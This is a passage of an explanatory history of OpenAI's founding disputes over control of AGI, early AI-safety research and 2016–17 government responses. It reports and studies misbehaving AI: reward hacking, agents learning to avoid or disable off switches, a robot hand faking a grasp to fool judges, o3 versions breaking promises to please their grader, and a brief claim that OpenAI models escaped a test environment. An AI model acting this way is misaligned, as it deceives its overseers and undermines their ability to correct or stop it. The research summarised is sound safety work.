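In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a real "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. A few days later Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits. Musk told him to go higher and added, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That phrase is a competitor's description, and Hassabis's own email contains nothing like it. But Musk probably meant it, since he wrote it in private and had nothing to gain from exaggerating. His fear that DeepMind would control AI led directly to higher salaries for OpenAI's recruits.

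That April, Musk gave his plainest account of why OpenAI existed, in a note to his chief of staff answering a question from The New York Times. Zuckerberg had called his fears hysterical. Musk replied that Microsoft's chatbot, Tay, had shown how quickly AI could turn bad. Although his example was a product that misbehaved, the remedy he drew from it concerned ownership. He wrote that the power of AI should be spread widely instead of belonging to a single firm or individual, and gave this as the reason for founding OpenAI.

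OpenAI did study loss of control. Its tax return for 2016, when it had 52 employees, lists building a safety team among its achievements, and some of its researchers wrote technical papers on the problem. When Musk asked Nvidia for an early supercomputer, he described the aim as "safe AGI" and hoped that OpenAI was not paving the road to hell with good intentions. The founders had made OpenAI a nonprofit partly to keep commercial pressure away from the research. By December, though, Musk was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake because people at OpenAI felt less urgency.

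### Four seats out of seven

In 2017 the founders decided they needed far more computing power. Sutskever told Musk in July that the hardware for AGI would probably cost less than $10 billion, which was still much more than they could expect in donations. That month Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. In August, an OpenAI program beat leading players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step, a company that could take investment. The main reasons for forming the company were the cost of computers and the wish to keep up with Google. Still, Sutskever suggested on a September call that its mission should be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI, according to notes published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

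They then had to decide who would control the company. One proposal gave Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 per cent each. Sutskever suggested that Musk appoint three directors and the other founders hold three seats between them, but Musk wanted to appoint four. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. Four seats would have given him a majority on a board of seven and a quarter of the votes on a board of 16.

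However, he proposed that a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, two votes against could block a new director. If Musk's four appointees voted together, they could have kept the board at seven, and preserved his majority, for as long as he liked. Any two of the other founders could also have blocked a new director, but that would only have preserved Musk's majority. His promise to give up control might have been sincere, but nobody could have made him keep it under these rules.

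Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

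The refusal came from fear that the wrong person would control AGI. This argument assumes that people would be able to control AGI, since a dictator would need a machine that obeyed him. The fear was probably not just a bargaining position, because in late August Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, had already listed a ban on one-person control of AGI as the two men's only non-negotiable demand. But Zilis also recorded disagreements about shares, and the two men admitted in their email that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because the hope of financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

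Brockman made the strongest statement about loss of control in January 2018, when he was trying to keep Musk involved. He wanted more work on safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and he said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He listed this rule among ways to keep the moral high ground, which he called their biggest tool, though always following it would have meant putting safety before beating DeepMind. In the same email he proposed a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, but more than eight years after the email, its models broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers.

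Musk left the board in February 2018. He had concluded that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and that only Tesla had any chance of competing. Around the time he left, Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, but Musk doubted that he could. People in these messages rarely proposed slowing AI development instead of joining it, and Zilis's proposal was limited to Hassabis.

### Two accounts in court

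At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI to a conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified that in 2015 Page had predicted a utopia and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. In Musk's account, Google had all the money, computers and talent, so he gave about $38 million to a nonprofit to counterbalance it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he did not oppose a for-profit arm if its profits were limited and it closed once the lab had worked out AGI. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves from a charity, and his lawyer told the jury that they had failed to put safety first, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Brockman's journal from November 2017 gives Musk some support,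 since Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk, and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him.

OpenAI says that everyone, including Musk, agreed in 2017 that the mission needed a for-profit company, and that Musk registered one. The others turned him down because he wanted a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and full control. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports an employee's testimony that Musk called him a "jackass" when challenged over AI safety. OpenAI says Musk left because he thought it would fail, and sued after it succeeded and he started a competitor, xAI.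 It also accuses him of quoting Brockman's journal selectively, and in the longer extracts Brockman and Sutskever do appear undecided about whether they could accept a nonprofit with enough money.

If Musk's story about Page is right, Google would have been the wrong owner because it might let AI escape human control. An owner who didn't mind machines replacing people would have little reason to keep them under control. Loss of control would then be a bigger motive than the emails suggest. But the story is Musk's recollection of a quarrel more than ten years old, which his biographer Walter Isaacson dates to 2013. The complaint in the messages quoted above is about DeepMind's ambition to rule, not about indifference to whether humans survive. Altman's memory of the remark about children is open to similar doubt, though the emails confirm the surrounding dispute over control.

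The verdict settled none of this, because the nine jurors found only that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the jury was only advisory and, under its verdict form, had to stop once it found the claims out of time. The judge adopted the finding two days later, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's claims about competition were still pending months afterwards.

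Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, drew a harsher conclusion than the court. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, he asked whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of it, and answered, "It's power." The emails partly support him, since the founders argued far more about who would hold power than about how to make a machine safe. But they also worried about dictatorship and extinction in messages they had no reason to expect the public to read. Both ambition and fear gave them reasons to found OpenAI, so the record can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

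### Could a safer rival make AI safer?

People who thought AI might be the greatest danger facing humanity had responded by creating another company to build it. They defended this with Altman's premise that nobody could stop the technology. If so, staying out would only leave it to people they trusted less, while a careful leading lab could set an example and give governments unbiased advice. In March 2016, Brockman also argued in draft answers for a magazine that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

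Whether founding a rival lab reduces the risk of losing control depends on how much it speeds everyone up. Suppose Google alone would have had a 20 per cent chance of losing control of the first AGI, a more careful rival would have had a 10 per cent chance, and the two were equally likely to get there first. Founding the rival would then cut the overall risk from 20 to 15 per cent. But if competition made both labs hurry and added more than 5 percentage points to the risk at each, the world would have been safer without the rival. These numbers are invented, and nobody knew the real ones in 2015. Musk pointed out in 2017 that a company that paused to check its system would fall behind one that didn't.

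Founding a rival lab seems a better response to the fear that the wrong owner would control AI, because even a lab no safer than Google would break Google's monopoly. This assumes that several developers would stay roughly equal. Stuart Russell, testifying for Musk's side, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, ABC News reported. If so, a second lab would do more to add another contender for sole control than to limit the first. A weak rival could even help the leader. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that Google could easily copy whatever OpenAI published and use it on a much larger scale.

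The charge that OpenAI sped up the race is plausible but impossible to prove, because nobody can know how the decade would have gone without it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI researchers brought forward their forecasts for human-level machines by more than a decade. OpenAI had also taken billions of dollars from Microsoft because it needed to keep up with Google. Seven of its former leaders founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in March 2023. Two months later, he texted Altman and others that he was concerned Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

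## How did researchers turn the fear into technical problems?

While OpenAI's founders argued about who should control AGI, some of its researchers were working with colleagues at rival laboratories on how to keep a machine under human control. Four papers from 2016 and 2017 restated parts of the public fear as problems that people could study with algebra, simulated robots and old video games.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

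Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, had read Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both warned about machines smarter than people. He found their work thought-provoking, but he wanted researchers to stick for now to the kinds of system people were already building. He told an interviewer that he had looked for a "middle space" between visions of the far future and scattered studies of particular faults (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). Faults in ordinary products had also worried him. Speech recognisers that worked well with clear American voices did terribly with accents or noise, and Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas.

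In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of an AI system. This excluded weapons that do what their commanders want. They noted that public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and thought accidents could be discussed usefully without such extreme cases. They described five problems that a fictional office-cleaning robot might have.

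If designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. A penalty for any change to the room would make the robot try to stop people from changing the room too. The designers might instead penalise the robot for having too much influence, but a standard measure of influence counts a button that cuts the power to a million homes as a single yes-or-no choice. The robot could even smash the vase to reduce this penalty, since it would then no longer have the option of breaking it.

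The robot might also score well without doing the job, which Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can cover its camera. If its designers notice that a busy robot uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Russell's dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner had the same fault. In one of the real cases, an automated design program that was supposed to produce a circuit for keeping time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

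In the most worrying version, a system tampers with whatever calculates its reward. If a person supplies the reward, the system has a reason to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and shutting the system down as soon as it exploited one. They admitted that a capable enough system might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and cheat elsewhere.

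Good supervision also takes time. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. If it asked the owner about every object, it would save the owner little work. It therefore has to work out a rule from a few answers, and it may get the rule wrong.

A robot that learns by trial and error might try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers had protected robot helicopters by programming a fixed escape manoeuvre for when they flew too low. That works as long as the engineers can foresee every danger, which is much harder for a system that runs a power grid.

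Finally, a robot may meet conditions its training did not cover. One that learned to clean factories might use harsh chemicals in an office or wash an office pet with soap. Machine learning systems often make such mistakes with high confidence, so their operators get no warning.

*Concrete Problems* proposes experiments but reports none, and only a few of its passages concern a machine that resists correction. Olah (2016) called the problems "minor issues today" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, his announcement of the paper for Google. But the paper gave engineers who disliked talk of superintelligence a respectable way to work on control. At White House meetings that summer, Conn had watched researchers insist on discussing only short-term issues, then bring up control themselves as soon as they described their own work.

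Later researchers continued to use the list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the cleaning robot to explain these risks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and finds that the original framework did not adequately cover some aspects of them.

### The "big red button"

A machine that learns from reward may learn to avoid being stopped if people often have to stop it. Orseau, at DeepMind, and Armstrong, at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. MIRI (2016), a Berkeley research institute where Armstrong was also an associate, announced the paper on 1 June.

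Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owners. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owners only wanted to keep it dry, but interrupting it changed the task. A robot that could reach its own stop button might learn to disable it for the same reason.

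Orseau and Armstrong first changed how an interruption appears in the robot's experience. When the operator presses the button, a separate set of instructions takes over the robot's behaviour, and the robot learns as if it had chosen to stop by itself. Whether it then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it learns from its own actions. They compared two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, which brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, they move the estimate a little towards a target:

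- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any action *a*′ available in the new situation
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the robot actually takes next

The number *γ* is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less, but this example ignores it. A robot outside can either carry a box for a reward of 1 or stop for a reward of 0. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1, because carrying is the best action available there, however often the operator forces the robot to stop. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, so if the operator forces a stop on half the trips, it assigns a value of 0.5, and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under standard conditions, a robot using Q-learning eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They fixed Sarsa by making it use the action the robot would have chosen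 if nobody had pressed the button.

The proof is about the long run, and it requires the button to fail sometimes at first, because a robot that people interrupt every time may never explore enough to learn its task. The chance that the button works then rises towards 100 per cent. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build this agent, but it served as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent machine must resist being shut down. Its button works with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) after *t* steps, so with natural logarithms it would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps.

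They also assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function, so their result does not help with a robot that has the wrong goal. They did not know whether the result would extend easily to policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. DeepMind and OpenAI used such methods a year later in their joint work on human preferences.

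Little of this appeared in the press. The abstract mentions an operator pressing "the big red button", and Business Insider used the phrase in its 3 June headline, *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016). Newsweek wrote of preventing an "out-of-control rogue agent". In *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful*, ITPro told readers that the button would stop AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule over the human race, though nothing in the paper limits how intelligent a machine can become. Fitting a switch to a machine is easy, and the research was about training the machine so that it does not learn to avoid the switch.

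The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* quoted Laurent Orseau, who had told the BBC that it was "sane to be concerned" but that current knowledge did not require people to worry. It also quoted Noel Sharkey, an AI expert at the University of Sheffield, who thought it would be even better if a program could detect its own errors and stop itself, and gave Tay as an example.

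### When is it worth leaving the switch alone?

Orseau and Armstrong had tried to stop interruptions from affecting what a machine learns. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions in which a machine would do better, by its own measure, if it left its off switch working. The four researchers, including Russell, were all at Berkeley, and their funders included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. They began with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". They wanted to know how hard that would be.

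In their game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a human. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot has only probabilities for its value. The robot aims to do as well as possible for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is above zero and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the probability-weighted average. Acting at once is worth E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative.

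Suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. A robot that disabled its switch and acted would lose 4 units of the expected value it is supposed to maximise.

People also make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. With one mistake in ten, it is still worth 5. At *e* = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought ignoring it could sometimes be right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

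The robot's uncertainty matters as much as the human's judgement. If the robot were certain that *U* was +10, acting would be worth 10 and waiting only 10 × (1 − *e*), so even a tiny chance of human error would make disabling the switch the better choice. The vacuum cleaner that locks its door is in this position because its only measure of success is dirt, so nothing its owner does can count as evidence that it has the wrong goal.

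In the paper itself, the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. With one setting of its formula, the human chooses wrongly nearly half the time when 1 unit is at stake, 27 per cent of the time when 10 units are, and less than 1 per cent when 50 are. This is optimistic, because people sometimes make terrible decisions about very important things. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and called the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

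Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A company that made its product easier to correct might make it less useful, and competitors would have a reason to sell more confident machines.

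The incentive to wait also shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain about what people want. If the robot could learn this some other way, it might do best to disable the switch, learn what people want, and then decide for itself. Researchers were still working on variants of the game eight years later, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

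In June 2017, researchers at DeepMind and its rival OpenAI published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to train machines for tasks whose goals nobody could write down precisely. Anybody can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to define one as a formula over a robot's joints and speeds, and a slightly wrong formula can lead to reward hacking.

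They had a second neural network learn the formula from human choices. The simulated robot starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one. The second network adjusts its estimates of reward to fit these choices, while reinforcement learning trains the robot to earn as much estimated reward as it can. The robot's new behaviour then provides clips for further comparisons.

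To learn from a choice, the network needs a rule that connects rewards with preferences. Let *R*<sub>1</sub> be the total reward it estimates for the first clip and *R*<sub>2</sub> the total for the second. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

exp(*R*<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(*R*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>2</sub>)),

where exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the totals matters, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. If the totals are 3 and 1, the chance is 88 per cent. If the person then picks the second clip, training lowers the estimate for the first and raises the one for the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which reduces 88 per cent to 84 and means that no prediction can exceed 95 per cent. They trained several of these networks at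 once and asked people mainly about clips on which the networks disagreed, although on some tasks this made the results worse.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. It needed 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The paper reports that a reward formula the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. The demonstration was impressive but was not a strict test, because the researchers made the comparisons themselves and had no score for measuring the quality of a backflip.

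Christiano and colleagues tested the method more strictly on tasks that did have a score, which they hid from the learning system. On simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the real score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The system beat standard reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro, probably because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, but it never got past the first level in Qbert. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, not much more than the $25 for computing.

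The method could fail when people gave all their judgements at the start of training. A program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up the same rally forever. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the program had moved on to situations nobody had judged, where the second network overestimated the reward. People could prevent this by giving judgements throughout training.

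The other failure involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips saw a flat picture and approved. The hand learned this without any intention to deceive, because training reinforced whatever behaviour people approved, whether or not the hand grasped the object. More of these mistaken judgements would have made the problem worse. OpenAI's researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

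### What the researchers took for granted

Engadget (2017) began its coverage of the work on human preferences by mentioning readers who feared that robots would exterminate or subjugate the human race. The connection had some basis, since each of the four papers refers to Bostrom's or Omohundro's work, and the researchers clearly knew these arguments. But the machines in the papers differ from the one that frightened the public.

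Hawking and Musk warned of situations in which people had already lost control to something cleverer than themselves, or were about to. The researchers assumed that people were still in charge and that designers could watch a system fail, change its reward and start again, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that engineers could build a robot whose only goal was to benefit a human, which was much of what the frightened public doubted.

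They also assumed that the people in charge were sensible and meant well. Orseau and Armstrong's operator has given the robot the right task, the human in the off-switch game usually knows what is good for her, and the people judging the backflip can recognize one. None of the papers covers a company that is rushing, or the kind of owner that OpenAI's founders feared.

The researchers expected small failures in simple systems to teach people how to prevent large ones later. Axios (2017) quotes Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, saying that the best way to prevent bad outcomes was to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today". This approach was reasonable. The robot hand supports it, because a toy problem revealed a weakness in the method before anybody used it on something important. But the approach could fail with a machine of the kind Bostrom described, which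 behaves well only while it is weak.

Researchers could also make their work sound more urgent when they wrote for the public. In October 2017, *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (Sutskever and Amodei, 2017) presented OpenAI's research to readers of The Wall Street Journal. Its headline was about the danger that *Concrete Problems* had set aside, but newspapers usually write their own headlines, so Sutskever and Amodei may not have chosen the word "existential".

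None of the four papers committed a company to anything. Google did not have to use interruptible learning in its products, and no law or contract required OpenAI to ask people for their preferences.

### From backflips to chatbots

Even so, the method used to teach the backflip became standard for training chatbots and is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chatbot training replaces the robot with a language model, a neural network that produces text. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers that the second network rates highly.

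Shekhar's *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?* calls the 2017 paper the origin of the technique behind ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites the main steps that followed: a 2020 paper on summarising text, which Paul Christiano and Amodei co-wrote, and a later one on training language models to follow instructions. OpenAI had presented the method as a step towards safe AI, but it also made chatbots more helpful, which probably did more to spread it than fear of losing control did. Companies had no comparable commercial reason to adopt the mathematical work on off switches.

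The weakness seen in the robot hand remains, because training still rewards what the judge approves of. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training teaches language models to aim for what their grader rewards, the grader being whatever process scores their answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model following the grader can't be told apart by its behavior from one following the developers, so the researchers had to separate the two.

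Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They used documents because a capable model might recognise a direct statement of the grader's preferences as a test. Then they gave the copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

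The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 later, even though the documents always said that OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

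The result shows a model learning to satisfy its grader instead of doing what its developers intend, on tasks far more complicated than grasping an object. The robot hand was easy to correct once somebody noticed the trick. Højmark and colleagues warn that this tendency may be harder to remove, because a model that correctly guesses what its grader will reward scores as well as one that does what its developers intend. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and their reinforcement learning was meant to improve their abilities, not to fit them to human preferences. The result therefore doesn't show that human ratings of chatbot answers have the same effect, or that a finished chatbot would break its promises as often.

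## What did governments do about it?

Only governments could order companies to use researchers' methods for keeping machines correctable. In 2016 and 2017, official bodies in Washington, London, Strasbourg and Beijing published their views on AI. Most of them knew about the warnings of superintelligence, but all gave more space to more immediate issues such as jobs, driverless cars and legal liability.

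### Washington

The White House science office held five public workshops on AI between May and July 2016, one of them on safety and control. It also invited written comments and received 161. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, published the government's conclusions on 12 October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council gave a fair account of the fear that machines might improve themselves until people could no longer understand or control them, and that humanity might become extinct "at worst".

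It then advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already posed, and pay for research on the more distant ones.

This is a good argument for research and testing, which are worth having whether or not the fears are justified, but it doesn't work for restraint. Few people would make every company pause its most advanced work because of the faults AI had in 2016, but someone who feared losing control of AI might, as Musk did when he called for a regulator in 2017. The council could leave such measures out only because it expected to have plenty of time.

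The covering letter to the council's report said machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the council also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, which gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. A footnote mentioned a review that found technology forecasts of more than ten years were rarely better than coin flips. To guard against surprise, the council wanted officials to watch for milestones, such as a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person. It asked companies to tell the government if a milestone was near. It recognized that competition might make laboratories more secretive, but did not suggest requiring them to report anything.

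President Obama was similarly relaxed in an interview with *Wired* that month. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes his answer. He said he had talked to people like Musk and thought it prudent to look for signs that general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, a later generation would "see it coming and figure it out". He joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. He had told his national security team to worry more about more immediate dangers. It was optimistic to assume that people would see the next advance coming, because AlphaGo had surprised experts only seven months earlier.

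The council was stricter about the control of ordinary systems. It reprinted the five cleaning robot problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author had spoken at the workshop on control. It wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" unless its developers could be justifiably confident that it was safe and controllable. A regulator could have based a rule on that sentence, but the recommendation that followed only encouraged AI researchers and safety engineers to work together.

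The council had more definite plans on other subjects. It thought automation would hurt low-paid workers most, and in December a second White House report called for "aggressive policy action" to help those who lost out. After discussing ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the council recommended that federal agencies take extra care to test any AI system they used for important decisions about individuals. It also wanted agencies to check that states did not spend federal grants on systems nobody could examine.

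Cars were the easiest case because regulators could count deaths. The council put the American death rate at about one per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the chance that a fleet covers 300 million miles without a death is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent. A company whose driverless cars drove that far without a death would have fairly good evidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Nobody had a similar figure for loss of control, so even a willing regulator would have struggled to say what a company had to prove.

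Some readers thought the council had played down the subject. The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suggested that the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison, and suspected that officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public.

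### What companies told the White House

Industry and researchers told the government what they wanted in written comments, which were due by 22 July, about two months before the Partnership on AI began. MIRI published a selection of those that dealt with safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as based on the assumption that machines could acquire a will and consciousness of their own, but Russell's argument depends on neither. X, a research company with the same owner as Google, agreed that the problems in *Concrete Problems* were the right ones for companies to keep in mind. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked the government to fund research on machines that learn what their users value.

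Boeing was the most worried company in the selection. Its respondent, Manuel Beltran, wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", though he was at least as troubled by the prospect of rich people copying their brains into computers.

Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. But he asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as high-speed trading on financial markets, so that people could still oversee them. Wiener had raised the same worry in 1960. Smith's request was the closest anyone in the selection came to proposing a binding rule about control.

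According to the council, commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise, and that agencies should adapt existing rules where necessary. The council's own view was similar. In *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), Robohub told its readers, many of whom build robots, that the most important news for researchers was that the White House was not pushing for broad regulation.

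### London

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out on the same day as the White House report. The committee had started its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists the bodies that sent written evidence for a session in May, including three with researchers who worried about human extinction: Bostrom's institute, CSER and the Future of Life Institute.

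The committee quoted the warning by Hawking, Russell and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. It noted that experts disagreed about whether or when such machines might arrive, but did not pursue the question further. Its pages on safety and control address the more modest question of how anybody can check that a system does what its makers intend.

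Engineers normally test a product before selling it, but a system that keeps learning after the sale may no longer behave as it did in the test. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the committee that "no clear paths exist" for checking systems whose behaviour changes over time. Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher, partly blamed his own field for pursuing slightly better results on well-defined problems and treating an understanding of the resulting programs as secondary. He thought this was improving. The committee cited *Concrete Problems* and DeepMind's research on interruption, which it called a "kill switch", as examples of new work.

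The committee concluded that it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. Its acting chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI was still a long way from *Star Wars* but that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact", according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. The committee wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to draw up principles and advise on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The British legislators therefore accepted that AI itself might one day need to be limited, a possibility the White House had not discussed.

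They were more critical of the government over jobs, because ministers had still not published a promised plan for teaching digital skills. They discussed the racist labels from Google's photo software as an example of bias. They also reported a government proposal to extend compulsory motor insurance to accidents that happen while a car is driving itself.

The UK government replied to Parliament's inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the reply's "signal" that ministers would draw on expert advice to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. The government later set up an advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) dates this to November 2017 and notes that AI researchers had proposed and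 campaigned for the centre.

### Strasbourg

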